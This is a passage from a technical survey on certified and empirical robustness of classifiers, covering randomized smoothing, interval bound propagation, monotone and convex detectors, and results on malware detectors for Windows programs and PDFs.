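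Abstention is a harder problem for a detector. An attacker who can't move an input far enough to change the true majority may still be able to make the vote nearly even, and the detector will then often abstain. If the defender lets such inputs through, the attacker has succeeded. Flagging them prevents this but adds false alarms, because the detector also abstains on some unaltered inputs. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates of 12% with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

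### What the vote costs

Certifying one image with randomized smoothing took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At 15 seconds each, certifying a million images a day would require 174 such cards running continuously, whereas a Lipschitz network provides a certified radius in one ordinary forward pass.

Classifying an image without certifying its radius takes much less computation. An ImageNet prediction using 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. A defender could use this quick vote for everyday scanning and certify only a test set, to estimate the share of inputs the detector can protect. But classifying 100 copies still takes about 100 times the computation of an ordinary detector.

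The choice of σ also affects accuracy. More noise permits larger radii but hides more of the image. The table shows the results for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 as the base model, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, these 2019 results are well ahead of LipNeXt, the 2026 Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues, which reached 22.4% certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 images, so their 37% has a standard error of about two points, far less than the difference. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and need no sampling.

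Spread over all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, an ℓ2 radius of 1 is only two-thirds of a step per value, so Gaussian smoothing offers very little protection against an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. (Smoothing for malware uses other kinds of noise, since adding fractions to the bytes of a program makes no sense.)

### Training the base model

The theorem holds no matter how the defender trained f, but the radius depends on how well f classifies noisy images. A network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones badly because they look very different. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same strength as the smoothing noise.

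Adversarial training enlarges the certified radii further. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) describes an attack designed for smoothed classifiers and uses it during training. The attack has to change the majority prediction across many noisy copies of an input, so changing the prediction on a single copy is not enough. Training with this attack substantially improved certified accuracy, and the resulting classifiers outperformed all earlier provable ℓ2 defences on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

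With σ = 0.5, raising the vote share pA from 0.9 to 0.99 nearly doubles the radius, from 0.64 to 1.16. This is good evidence that adversarial training and certification work well together. If the training attack is too weak, the defender will see smaller certified radii, whereas adversarial training alone could give a false impression of robustness.

Cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them can also improve the vote. The theorem allows f to be a denoiser followed by a classifier trained on ordinary images. Diffusion models are suitable denoisers because they learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise. A 2022 method by Carlini and others, which Hu and colleagues cite as an example of randomized smoothing, uses a diffusion model in this way. The defender can then use an accurate existing classifier without retraining it on noise, and improving either model can enlarge the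 radii.

Unlike diffusion purification, denoised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, because it adds noise in a fixed way and counts votes. It may still be a poor choice for detecting generated images. The denoiser's output is itself computer-generated, and both the noise and the denoising could remove the faint traces that distinguish a generated image from a photograph.

### Pushing an interval through a network

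Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. If the upper bound for an input is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation to produce such a bound. It replaces each feature with the range of values the attacker can give it, then computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer.

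Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) on the input x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. The attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, at 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and highest in the opposite case, at 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron's output h lies between 0 and 0.5.

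Suppose the detector's score is 1 − h and it flags anything that scores at least 0.4. The score then lies between 0.5 and 1, so this malicious input is certified against every change in the box. For a whole layer with weights W, the midpoints of the ranges are multiplied by W and the half-widths by |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this takes roughly as much compute as two ordinary runs of the network.

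### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The range is exact for a single neuron, but IBP introduces errors when it combines neurons. Suppose a second neuron computes the same thing as the first, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the true result is always zero. IBP treats the two ranges as independent, so it allows one neuron to be 0 while the other is 0.5, and returns a range from −0.5 to 0.5.

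These errors multiply from layer to layer. For example, a layer that rotates two features by 45 degrees has weights of ±0.707. Its matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every change. But the absolute weights for each output add up to 1.414, and IBP widens the range by that factor. Eight such layers make a full turn and return the input unchanged, yet the IBP range is 16 times too wide. After 20 layers, it is 1,024 times too wide.

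Networks that resist attacks can still have useless IBP bounds. De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its average IBP loss was about 980,000, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Training the same network on the IBP loss reduced that loss to 1.92, but clean accuracy fell from 77.1% to 39.4%. To keep the bounds tight, training has to restrict the weights and switch off many neurons, which leaves the network less able to tell the classes apart.

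Computing tighter bounds during training often produces worse networks, because these bounds can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, which makes them harder to minimise. The evidence is mixed, however. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared IBP with CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds for the final output. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 32.6% of images and IBP 35.3%. At the smaller budget of 2/255, CROWN-IBP did better, with 57.1% against 56.0%.

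### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

A defender can train with one bound and then prove robustness with a slower verifier that splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Where a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier treats the two possibilities separately, which narrows the computed ranges of neuron values in each case. Each split can double the number of cases, so the method is practical only if training has left few such ReLUs.

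SABR first runs PGD to find a damaging input, then applies IBP only to a small box containing it, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose a feature is 0.6, the budget is 0.1 and the attack raises the feature to 0.7. With a box one-fifth of the full size, SABR covers values from 0.66 to 0.70 instead of 0.5 to 0.7. The ranges that IBP passes through the network start five times narrower, so training restricts the weights less.

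MTL-IBP keeps the full box but averages the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · PGD loss + α · IBP loss

If the PGD loss is 0.3 and the IBP loss is 5, setting α to 0.01 gives a worst-case loss estimate of 0.35, and setting it to 0.5 gives 2.65. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.3 and 5, and a larger α makes the estimate more cautious.

On deep networks, the IBP loss can be large enough to dominate the average. With an IBP loss of one million, even α = 0.1 gives a total of about 100,000. De Palma and colleagues also tested Exp-IBP, which multiplies the PGD loss to the power 1 − α by the IBP loss to the power α. With the same numbers, the total is 1.35. In their tests on an 18-layer network at 8/255, MTL-IBP certified almost none of the validation images with IBP bounds, while Exp-IBP certified nearly 20%.

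### Certified and adversarial training under attack

Mao and colleagues trained one seven-layer network with each method and tuned each method separately. EDAC is a stronger version of adversarial training. The results below are for CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reached 91.3% clean accuracy.

| ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
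| 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

The adversarially trained networks faced AutoAttack, while the others faced PGD combined with the verifier's own search for errors, which Mao and colleagues consider slightly stronger on those networks. The zeros mean only that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they are little evidence of whether those networks are robust.

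The main benefit of certified training is much less uncertainty about robustness. The IBP network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 35.3% and 35.5% on these test images. For the network trained with PGD, we have only an upper bound of 35.9%. The main drawback of certified training is lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP matches PGD training under attack but is 24 points less accurate on unaltered images. It is also more than six points less accurate than EDAC under attack.

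SABR and MTL-IBP help most at small budgets. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is eight percentage points higher than plain IBP's, but at 8/255 the difference is 0.1 points and most of the gain is in clean accuracy. Part of the progress claimed in earlier papers also disappeared with careful tuning. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, the best recent method had appeared to reduce the share of uncertified images by about 8% relative to IBP, but the reduction was 2.5% when both were properly tuned.

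Combining several certified networks would not certify the hardest inputs, because the networks tend to fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues trained six networks on handwritten digits with different certified training methods and a perturbation budget of 0.1. Of the 10,000 test images, 93 were not certified by any of the six. There would be almost no such images if the networks failed independently.

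De Palma and colleagues used AutoAttack for both kinds of training and extended the comparison to larger budgets. Their results on CIFAR-10, also with a seven-layer network, are averages over five runs:

| ℓ∞ budget | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack | IBP training: clean | IBP training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 77.1% | 40.1% | 39.4% | 29.4% |
| 16/255 | 58.4% | 21.1% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
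| 24/255 | 40.0% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 16.7% |

On CIFAR-10, IBP overtakes PGD training at the larger budgets, although the difference at 16/255 is within the margin of error. The advantage at 24/255 is of little practical use because both methods score only a few points above 10%, which a classifier can get under any attack by giving every image the same label. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, PGD training scored 6.2% and IBP scored 3.8%.

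The IBP network here did about six points worse at 8/255 than the one Mao and colleagues trained, so differences of a few points between papers may reflect tuning more than the method.

### Combining bounds with attacks

Bounds can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. At 24/255, a network that De Palma and colleagues trained with a one-step attack had only 0.2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

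They then added a penalty called ForwAbs to the same one-step training. It passes the attacker's budget through the network with every weight made positive and the activations removed, and penalises the total width that comes out. This adds only one run of the network per step. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 14.4%, compared with 11.5% for five-step PGD training, but clean accuracy was much lower, at 30.2% against 49.3%. At 8/255, where the one-step attack already worked, the penalty made almost no difference.

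A newer approach transfers what an adversarially trained network has learned to one that a verifier can handle. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) first trains a teacher network with PGD, then trains a student network on a certified loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher's internal features. The penalty is based on the largest difference that IBP's bounds allow when the student is attacked. If IBP puts one of the student's features between 0.2 and 0.9 and the teacher's value is 0.5, the largest possible squared difference is 0.4², or 0.16, which training reduces.

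De Palma reports that student networks balance clean and certified accuracy significantly better than networks trained with the same certified methods alone, and that they have far better certified accuracy than their teachers. This works only if the teacher is robust. De Palma still describes the loss of clean accuracy from making networks verifiable as significant.

For a detector, the IBP loss only needs to bound the lowest score that each malicious input can reach. The input ranges can also be large or asymmetric. If attackers can add up to 50 sections to a program but can't remove any, the range for a file with five sections runs from 5 to 55. But such a wide range makes the bounds much looser, and it still doesn't cover attackers who add more than 50 sections.

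## Monotone and convex detectors for one-sided attacks

Malware authors want a detector to pass a malicious file as harmless, never the reverse. They can add content to a file more easily than they can remove it, because removing content may break the attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, mention that lengthening a malicious PDF to 7,050,000 bytes could get it past Gmail's scanner.

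Designers can exploit this asymmetry by choosing features that added content can raise but never lower, and a monotone score, which never falls when a feature rises. An attacker then cannot lower the score by adding content, so a file the detector already flags stays flagged.

### A proof in three lines

Suppose the detector flags a program P, and the attacker turns it into P′ using any number of allowed transformations. Gimenez and colleagues prove that the detector also flags P′:

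1. φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) for every feature, because no allowed transformation lowers a feature.
2. f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), because the score never falls when features rise.
3. f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, because the detector flagged P, so f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ as well.

The proof covers an attacker who knows every weight and adds a gigabyte of harmless code, because it doesn't depend on a perturbation budget or a gradient.

A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. A neural network is monotone if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU. For a decision tree to be monotone, each split has to send larger values to a branch whose predictions are at least as high as those of the other branch. If attackers can only lower a feature, the designer can reverse its sign and apply the same constraints.

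Conversely, Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector on reworked features. So if an accurate robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotone one does too. The result has limited practical use because the reworked feature can be the detector's own score, and the proof doesn't show how to find good features.

### Counts and proportions

The proof fails if an allowed addition can lower even one feature that the detector uses. Suppose 200,000 of a malicious program's million bytes have the value 144. The detector treats a large share of such bytes as suspicious and flags the program, where the share is 20%. The attacker then appends a million bytes with other values, which lowers the share to 10%. The score can now fall below the threshold even though the attacker removed nothing and the score is monotone.

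The number of such bytes is still 200,000, so a detector that used the count instead of the share would not have this weakness. Averages have the same problem as shares. Gimenez and colleagues point out that EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, contains histograms with this problem. They chose 40 features of their own that an attacker without the source code would find hard to lower, such as the number of sections, the total entropy of a section (a measure of how random its bytes look) and the number of statically imported functions. They also included signs of tampering, such as a removed signature.

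Even these features depend on the threat model, and Gimenez and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only while the defender's assumptions about attackers stay up to date.

### What a monotone detector can't learn

A monotone detector can't treat content that an attacker can add as evidence that a file is harmless. Suppose it uses only the number of sections and the number of imported functions, and flags a malicious program with 5 sections and 60 functions. It then also has to flag every office program with 8 sections and 200 functions. Adding features helps because the office program may score lower than the malicious one on one of them, but the designer has to find features on which harmless programs score low.

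Incer and colleagues enforced monotonicity in a malware detector in 2018. According to Chen and colleagues, the detector's temporal detection rate, which measures detection of malware newer than the training data, was 62% in tests on more than 1.1 million programs. The constraint had lowered this rate by 13%. Even if its robustness proof is sound, a detector that misses more than a third of new malware before anyone attacks it gives attackers little reason to disguise their files.

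### Capping the weights

Demontis and colleagues took a less restrictive approach in 2017 with a linear detector for Android malware. They limited the size of each weight so that no single feature could change the score much.

Suppose each feature is 1 if an app contains a particular item and 0 otherwise, and a malicious app scores 2.9 above the threshold. An attacker can evade the detector by changing two features if their weights are 1.6 and 1.5. If no weight exceeds 0.25, the attacker has to change at least twelve. But the detector then has to rely on more features, which can reduce its accuracy if a few features carry most of the information.

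A cap on weights limits the damage from both additions and removals, whereas monotonicity does not protect against removals. But a cap only raises the number of changes an attacker must make, and a minimum of twelve does little to stop an attacker whose tool can make a hundred harmless additions automatically. The designer can combine the two ideas by forbidding negative weights on features that additions can raise and capping the weights on features that attackers can lower.

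### Convex scores

Pfrommer and colleagues designed feature-convex networks in 2023 for tasks where only one class needs a certificate. Their networks have a convex score, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. If g is the score and the detector flags inputs with g(x) ≥ 0, then for any change δ

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

The right-hand side is the tangent at x. The attacker lowers it fastest by moving against the gradient, and a change of length ε can lower it by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is the largest amount by which the tangent can change per unit of distance. It depends on how the defender measures distance:

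| Norm that limits the change | Dual norm of the gradient |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Its ℓ2 length |
| ℓ∞ | The sum of its absolute entries |
| ℓ1 (the sum of all the changes) | Its largest absolute entry |

The detector can't miss the input while the tangent stays at or above zero, so

certified radius = g(x) / (dual norm of ∇g(x))

Suppose g(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² − 4 and a malicious input is at (3, 4). Its score is 9 + 16 − 4 = 21, and the gradient there is (6, 8), which has an ℓ2 length of 10. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore 21/10, or 2.1. The ℓ∞ radius is 21/14, or 1.5, and the ℓ1 radius is 21/8, or about 2.63. The detector misses only inputs inside a circle of radius 2 around the origin, so the true ℓ2 distance to an error is 3. The certified ℓ2 radius is smaller because the score curves upward, away from its tangent.

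This score has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope keeps growing with distance from the origin. A 1-Lipschitz network bounds the slope everywhere, but the formula for a convex network uses only the slope at the input. The defender can compute this slope with one forward and one backward pass, without noisy copies of the input or a verifier. For a linear detector, the ℓ1 version of the formula divides the score by the largest weight, which Demontis and colleagues capped.

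The formula certifies only inputs that the detector flags. For an input that the detector passes, the inequality only limits how quickly the score can fall, while a false alarm requires the score to rise. This suits a malware detector, as long as the designer makes "malicious" the class with positive scores. If the classes were reversed, the detector would have certificates only for harmless files.

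In an ordinary network, a zero gradient may indicate gradient masking, but a convex score with a zero gradient is at its lowest possible value. If that value is positive, the detector flags every input and is useless.

### Building a convex network

A network's score is convex if every weight between hidden layers is nonnegative and every activation is convex and nondecreasing, as ReLU is. Direct connections from the input can have weights of either sign, so the score doesn't have to be monotone. If those weights are also nonnegative, the score is monotone and convex.

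If a detector with a convex score passes two files, it must also pass any file whose features lie on the straight line between theirs. Suppose the number of sections is the only feature, harmless files have 2 or 10 sections, and a malicious file has 6. A detector that passes the harmless files must then also pass the malicious one.

Pfrommer and colleagues allow a fixed preprocessing step before the convex network, which can remove this obstacle. For example, the designer can add the feature |x − 6|, which is 4 for both harmless files and 0 for the malicious one. The score 1 − |x − 6| is linear in the new feature, so the detector can flag the file with 6 sections and pass those with 2 and 10. A change of 1 in x can change both x and |x − 6| by 1, so the preprocessing step has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of √2. The certified radius must be divided by that constant, which gives 0.71 for the malicious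 file, while the true distance to the boundary is 1.

The tangent can also be used to certify against one-sided attacks. If the attacker can only raise a feature and its entry in the gradient is positive, the change raises the tangent, so the designer can leave that entry out of the dual norm. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker can only raise x₁ but can move x₂ either way. Only the gradient entry for x₂, which is 8, then counts towards the norm, and the certified ℓ2 radius grows from 2.1 to 2.63. Additions of any size are safe, and removals are certified up to that radius. In fact, no attack of any size would work in this example, because x₁ ≥ 3 keeps the score at 5 or more.

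### Smoothing an executable

Defenders who apply randomized smoothing to programs usually replace the Gaussian noise with ablation, which hides part of the file or some of its features in each copy. *DRSM*, a 2023 method by Saha and colleagues, shows the classifier one window of bytes at a time and certifies the file against changes to a run of adjacent bytes. The windows are fixed, so the vote across them involves no randomness.

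Suppose a file has 24 windows and the vote is 18 to 6 for "malicious". An attacker who controls five windows can narrow the vote only to 13 to 11, so the detector still flags the file. If each window is 80,000 bytes, overwriting up to 320,000 consecutive bytes affects at most five windows. But if the attacker can append 13 new windows that all look harmless, the vote becomes 19 to 18 for "harmless".

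Flagging a file whenever any of its windows looks malicious would remove this limit. This rule is monotone in the number of windows, so adding a window can't cancel an existing alarm. However, it makes false alarms more likely on long harmless files, and an attacker can still alter the window that raised the alarm.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to the 2,381 EMBER features of Windows programs instead of the bytes. They divide the features into groups of about 50 and make 50 copies of each program's features. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. The detector takes a majority vote over the copies, and they derive a certificate from the share of votes. They target metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own instructions while keeping its behaviour.

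These settings hide too little for the usual proof to work. If the attacker changes one feature, its group survives in 80% of the copies, and 90% of the surviving features get no noise, so the classifier sees the attacker's exact value in 72% of the copies. The vote count can't rule out that the classifier would change its answer on all of them, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the file against a single changed feature. A certificate would need an additional assumption about the classifier. If the detector kept only 20% of the groups, a change to one group would affect at most 20% of the votes, but the classifier would have far less evidence.

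According to Gimenez and colleagues, Huang and colleagues' earlier 2023 smoothing method for detecting malware in Windows programs also significantly reduced accuracy.

### Learning which features to combine

Some attacks on malware detectors lower one feature and raise another. For example, an attacker may replace a program's seven calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to a near equivalent, CreateFileEx, which lowers one count by seven and raises the other by seven. A monotone detector that uses the two counts as separate features cannot rely on either, but the replacement does not change their sum.

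Gimenez and colleagues built a framework called ERDALT to find such combinations from examples of attacks. For each example, they subtract the original program's features from those of the altered program. The result is a perturbation vector, which for one replaced call is −1 for CreateFile, +1 for CreateFileEx and 0 for everything else. The detector has two parts:

- a linear layer L, which training pushes towards L(δ) ≥ 0 for every perturbation vector δ in the examples;
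- a monotone network, which computes the score from the output of L.

If the attacker applies several transformations that change the features by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the output of L changes by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …, because L is linear. Every term is at least zero, so the monotone network's score can't fall. The sum of the two function counts meets the condition that each term is at least zero, because the −1 and +1 cancel.

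The proof requires the set of possible perturbation vectors to be finite and known during training, so a transformation must have the same effect on every program. Histogram counts usually meet this requirement, but proportions don't, since appending 1,000 bytes changes them much more in a small program than in a large one. Attackers can also use transformations missing from the examples. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

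### Eight attacks on Windows malware

Gimenez and colleagues compared these approaches on real Windows programs. They trained each detector on 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 harmless ones. The test set contained 4,611 harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 families that were not in the training set.

They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. To measure robustness, they chose 200 malicious programs that the detector caught, ran eight black-box attacks on each for up to 60 seconds per attack, and counted the programs that the detector still caught under all eight. The attacks all came from the secml-malware toolkit and preserved the programs' behaviour.

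The first comparison used no special defence apart from the choice of features and model:

| Model | 40 chosen features: AUC | Robustness | EMBER: AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
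| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

On the chosen features, the monotone models resisted every attack, as the proof predicts, but their AUC was 16 to 21 points lower than that of the same kind of model without the constraint. The ordinary network also resisted every attack, so the resistance in this test came mostly from the features. With these features, an ordinary network is clearly the better choice against these eight attacks, but it has no guarantee against a white-box attacker because additions can lower its score.

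On EMBER, the monotonicity constraint lowered AUC and didn't improve robustness. The monotone network resisted attacks on 21 fewer programs than the ordinary one. If adding to a program can lower a feature's value, monotonicity can help the attacker, because lowering a feature never raises the score.

The second comparison used EMBER throughout and gave every defence 1,033 adversarial examples to learn from. Feature selection kept only the features whose values did not decrease in any adversarial example.

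| Defence | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | see below |
| Adversarial training | Boosted trees | 97.6% | see below |
| Adversarial training | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | see below |
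| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

Gimenez and colleagues report one robustness figure for adversarial training, 95.5%, beside the three models, and write that about 95% of attacks failed. The figure may be an average or may apply to only one model, so it can't be used to rank the three.

With 200 programs, the difference between 95.5% and ERDALT's 96.0% is a single program, and a score of 100% is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%. The clearest difference is in detection, where adversarial training did not reduce AUC compared with the undefended models, while feature selection reduced it by 1 point for the random forest and 3.7 points for the ordinary boosted trees.

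The random forest with feature selection looks like the best compromise in the table, since it kept an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack in the table. However, only the monotone trees in that group have a proof of robustness, and the proof covers only transformations that lower none of the selected features. If a new transformation lowers one of them, all three detectors are exposed.

In an ablation of ERDALT, an ordinary network resisted attacks on 82.0% of the programs. Adding the linear layer raised this to 91.0%, and also making the rest of the network monotone raised it to 96.0%. Making the network monotone without adding the linear layer lowered it from 82.0% to 71.5%. The linear layer also kept more features than the selection method did, by combining byte and string features that are fragile individually.

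All eight attacks were black-box, so the experiment didn't test the detectors against an attacker who knows their weights. The monotone models' white-box protection on the chosen features depends on the proof and on the assumption that no allowed transformation lowers a feature's value. Adversarial training has no such proof, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) warns that it often fails against new attack strategies.

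Adversarial training on working programs doesn't necessarily solve this. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) reports that, in experiments on Android malware, training on realizable examples (ones an attacker could build) improved robustness only under certain conditions. The model's architecture and the structure of the feature space mattered a great deal, so the success of adversarial training on EMBER may not carry over to another platform.

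### Insertions and deletions in PDFs

Chen and colleagues also tested monotone detectors against white-box attackers, using PDF malware. A PDF is a tree of objects, with branches for pages, metadata, scripts and so on. Their detectors use 3,514 features, each 1 if a particular path through the tree exists and 0 otherwise. Inserting an object can therefore only raise features, and deleting one can only lower them.

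They measured an attack by how many of the 42 branches directly under the root it changes. This allows very large edits, since adding a thousand harmless pages changes only the branch for pages. That branch covers 1,195 features, so an attacker who inserts pages can choose among up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ feature lists.

Their own detectors are neural networks trained with certified training. For malicious PDFs only, training computes the range of scores an attacker can reach by inserting or deleting content in a branch, and adds the worst-case loss to the ordinary loss. The method, symbolic interval analysis, resembles interval bound propagation but tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, which gives tighter ranges.

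This restriction and the limit on the number of branches were meant to keep the false positive rate low. Two earlier attempts at adversarial training for malware detection had raised it to as much as 85% for PDFs and 67% for Android apps. Without a limit on the attack, altered malware can look so much like harmless files that training makes the detector flag both.

The table gives the share of malicious PDFs that each detector provably still flags. The monotone detector is a set of 100 boosted trees. Only one of the two certified networks was also trained against unlimited insertions.

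| Detector | False positives | Insert in one branch | Insert anywhere | Delete one branch | Delete two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 87.5% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Certified for one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| Certified for one branch and unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

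The monotone trees do best against unlimited insertions, where monotonicity itself guarantees their robustness. Chen and colleagues use overall accuracy as the trees' score, but the guarantee depends on the detection rate. Given the false positive rate, the trees missed only about 11 of 3,448 malicious PDFs, so their detection rate is closer to 99.7%.

For a monotone detector, removing a whole branch of a file is the most damaging deletion an attacker can make within that branch, so robustness to such deletions is simple to check. Fewer than 8% of the malicious PDFs passed this check. Some of the deletions would also remove the exploit, so a real attacker could not use all of them.

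A false positive rate of 1.78% means about 48 false alarms on the 2,698 harmless test files, compared with 2 for the ordinary network and 15 for the network certified for one branch. Resisting unlimited insertions leads to many more false alarms with either method, since the network certified for them had about 51. The collection is also small, and Incer and colleagues' monotone detector did much worse on a far larger one.

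The adversarially trained network shows how far attack results can differ from proofs. A gradient attacker who could insert content in one branch failed on 84.6% of the malicious PDFs, but the verifier could certify none. When the attacker could insert content anywhere, the failure rate rose to 94.7%. The detector can't be more robust to this attacker, who can make all the same changes and more, so the higher rate means that the attack missed evasions that exist.

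### White-box attacks without a limit

Chen and colleagues then let white-box attackers insert and delete any features. For the monotone trees, they used an optimisation solver to search for the fewest changes needed to evade detection. This attack succeeded on all 3,416 malicious PDFs tested, with at most 15 changes each. The network certified for one branch still detected 10.5% of the PDFs after a gradient attack made 15 changes, and 7.4% after 200,000 rounds.

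This comparison favours the networks, because the solver searches for the best possible attack on the trees while a gradient attack may miss evasions. None of the feature lists that fooled the trees produced a malicious PDF when converted, because the attack had deleted the exploit. Similarly, on average, the networks resisted 94.25% of the PDFs built from the gradient attacks' evasive feature lists, but only 0.62% of the lists themselves.

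To get around this, the researchers also used a black-box attack that edits real PDFs at random, keeps the edits that lower the score, and runs the results in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. For every starting file, the attack eventually evaded the network certified for one branch, but it needed at least 159 feature changes, compared with 49 for the ordinary network. It made little progress against the monotone trees because it kept deleting the exploit.

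An adaptive version of the attack evaded the monotone trees on every file with at most ten feature changes, and sometimes with one. It moved the exploit from one trigger point in the PDF to another, which deleted the old path and added a new one without breaking the malware. An adaptive attack that spread its edits over many branches needed at least 263 changes to evade the network certified for one branch. A network certified for unlimited insertions as well still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack that combined the two methods.

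Moving the exploit to another trigger point lowers one feature and raises another, as replacing CreateFile with CreateFileEx does. A designer who knew of this trick could merge all the trigger points into one feature, which the move would not change. The monotone trees would then resist the move, but the designer has to find each such trick before the attacker does.

An attacker can also start from a harmless PDF and inject the malicious objects into it. Chen and colleagues made 250 working files this way. The ordinary, adversarially trained and one-branch certified networks caught none of them. The monotone trees caught 48.8%, and the network certified for unlimited insertions caught 50.8%, five more files than the trees. A monotone detector is guaranteed to catch such a file only if it would flag the injected objects alone, and many exploits look suspicious only together with the rest of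 the original malware.

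## How much accuracy each approach costs

Most robust classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than ordinary ones do, and researchers disagree about why. This drop in accuracy should shrink over time if it comes from too little data, too small a network or poor training, but no training method can remove it if the task itself forces it.

### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. With 100 weak features, and "malicious" and "harmless" as the two classes, the argument runs as follows:

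1. The strong feature is +1 or −1. It matches the class (+1 for malicious, −1 for harmless) 95% of the time.
2. Each weak feature varies around an average of 0.3 for malicious inputs and −0.3 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 62% of the time.
3. The average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so 0.3 is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average has a clean accuracy of 99.9%.
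4. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 moves the average from 0.3 to −0.3. The same classifier is then right 0.1% of the time.
5. The attack moves a strong feature of 1 only to 0.4, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses this feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

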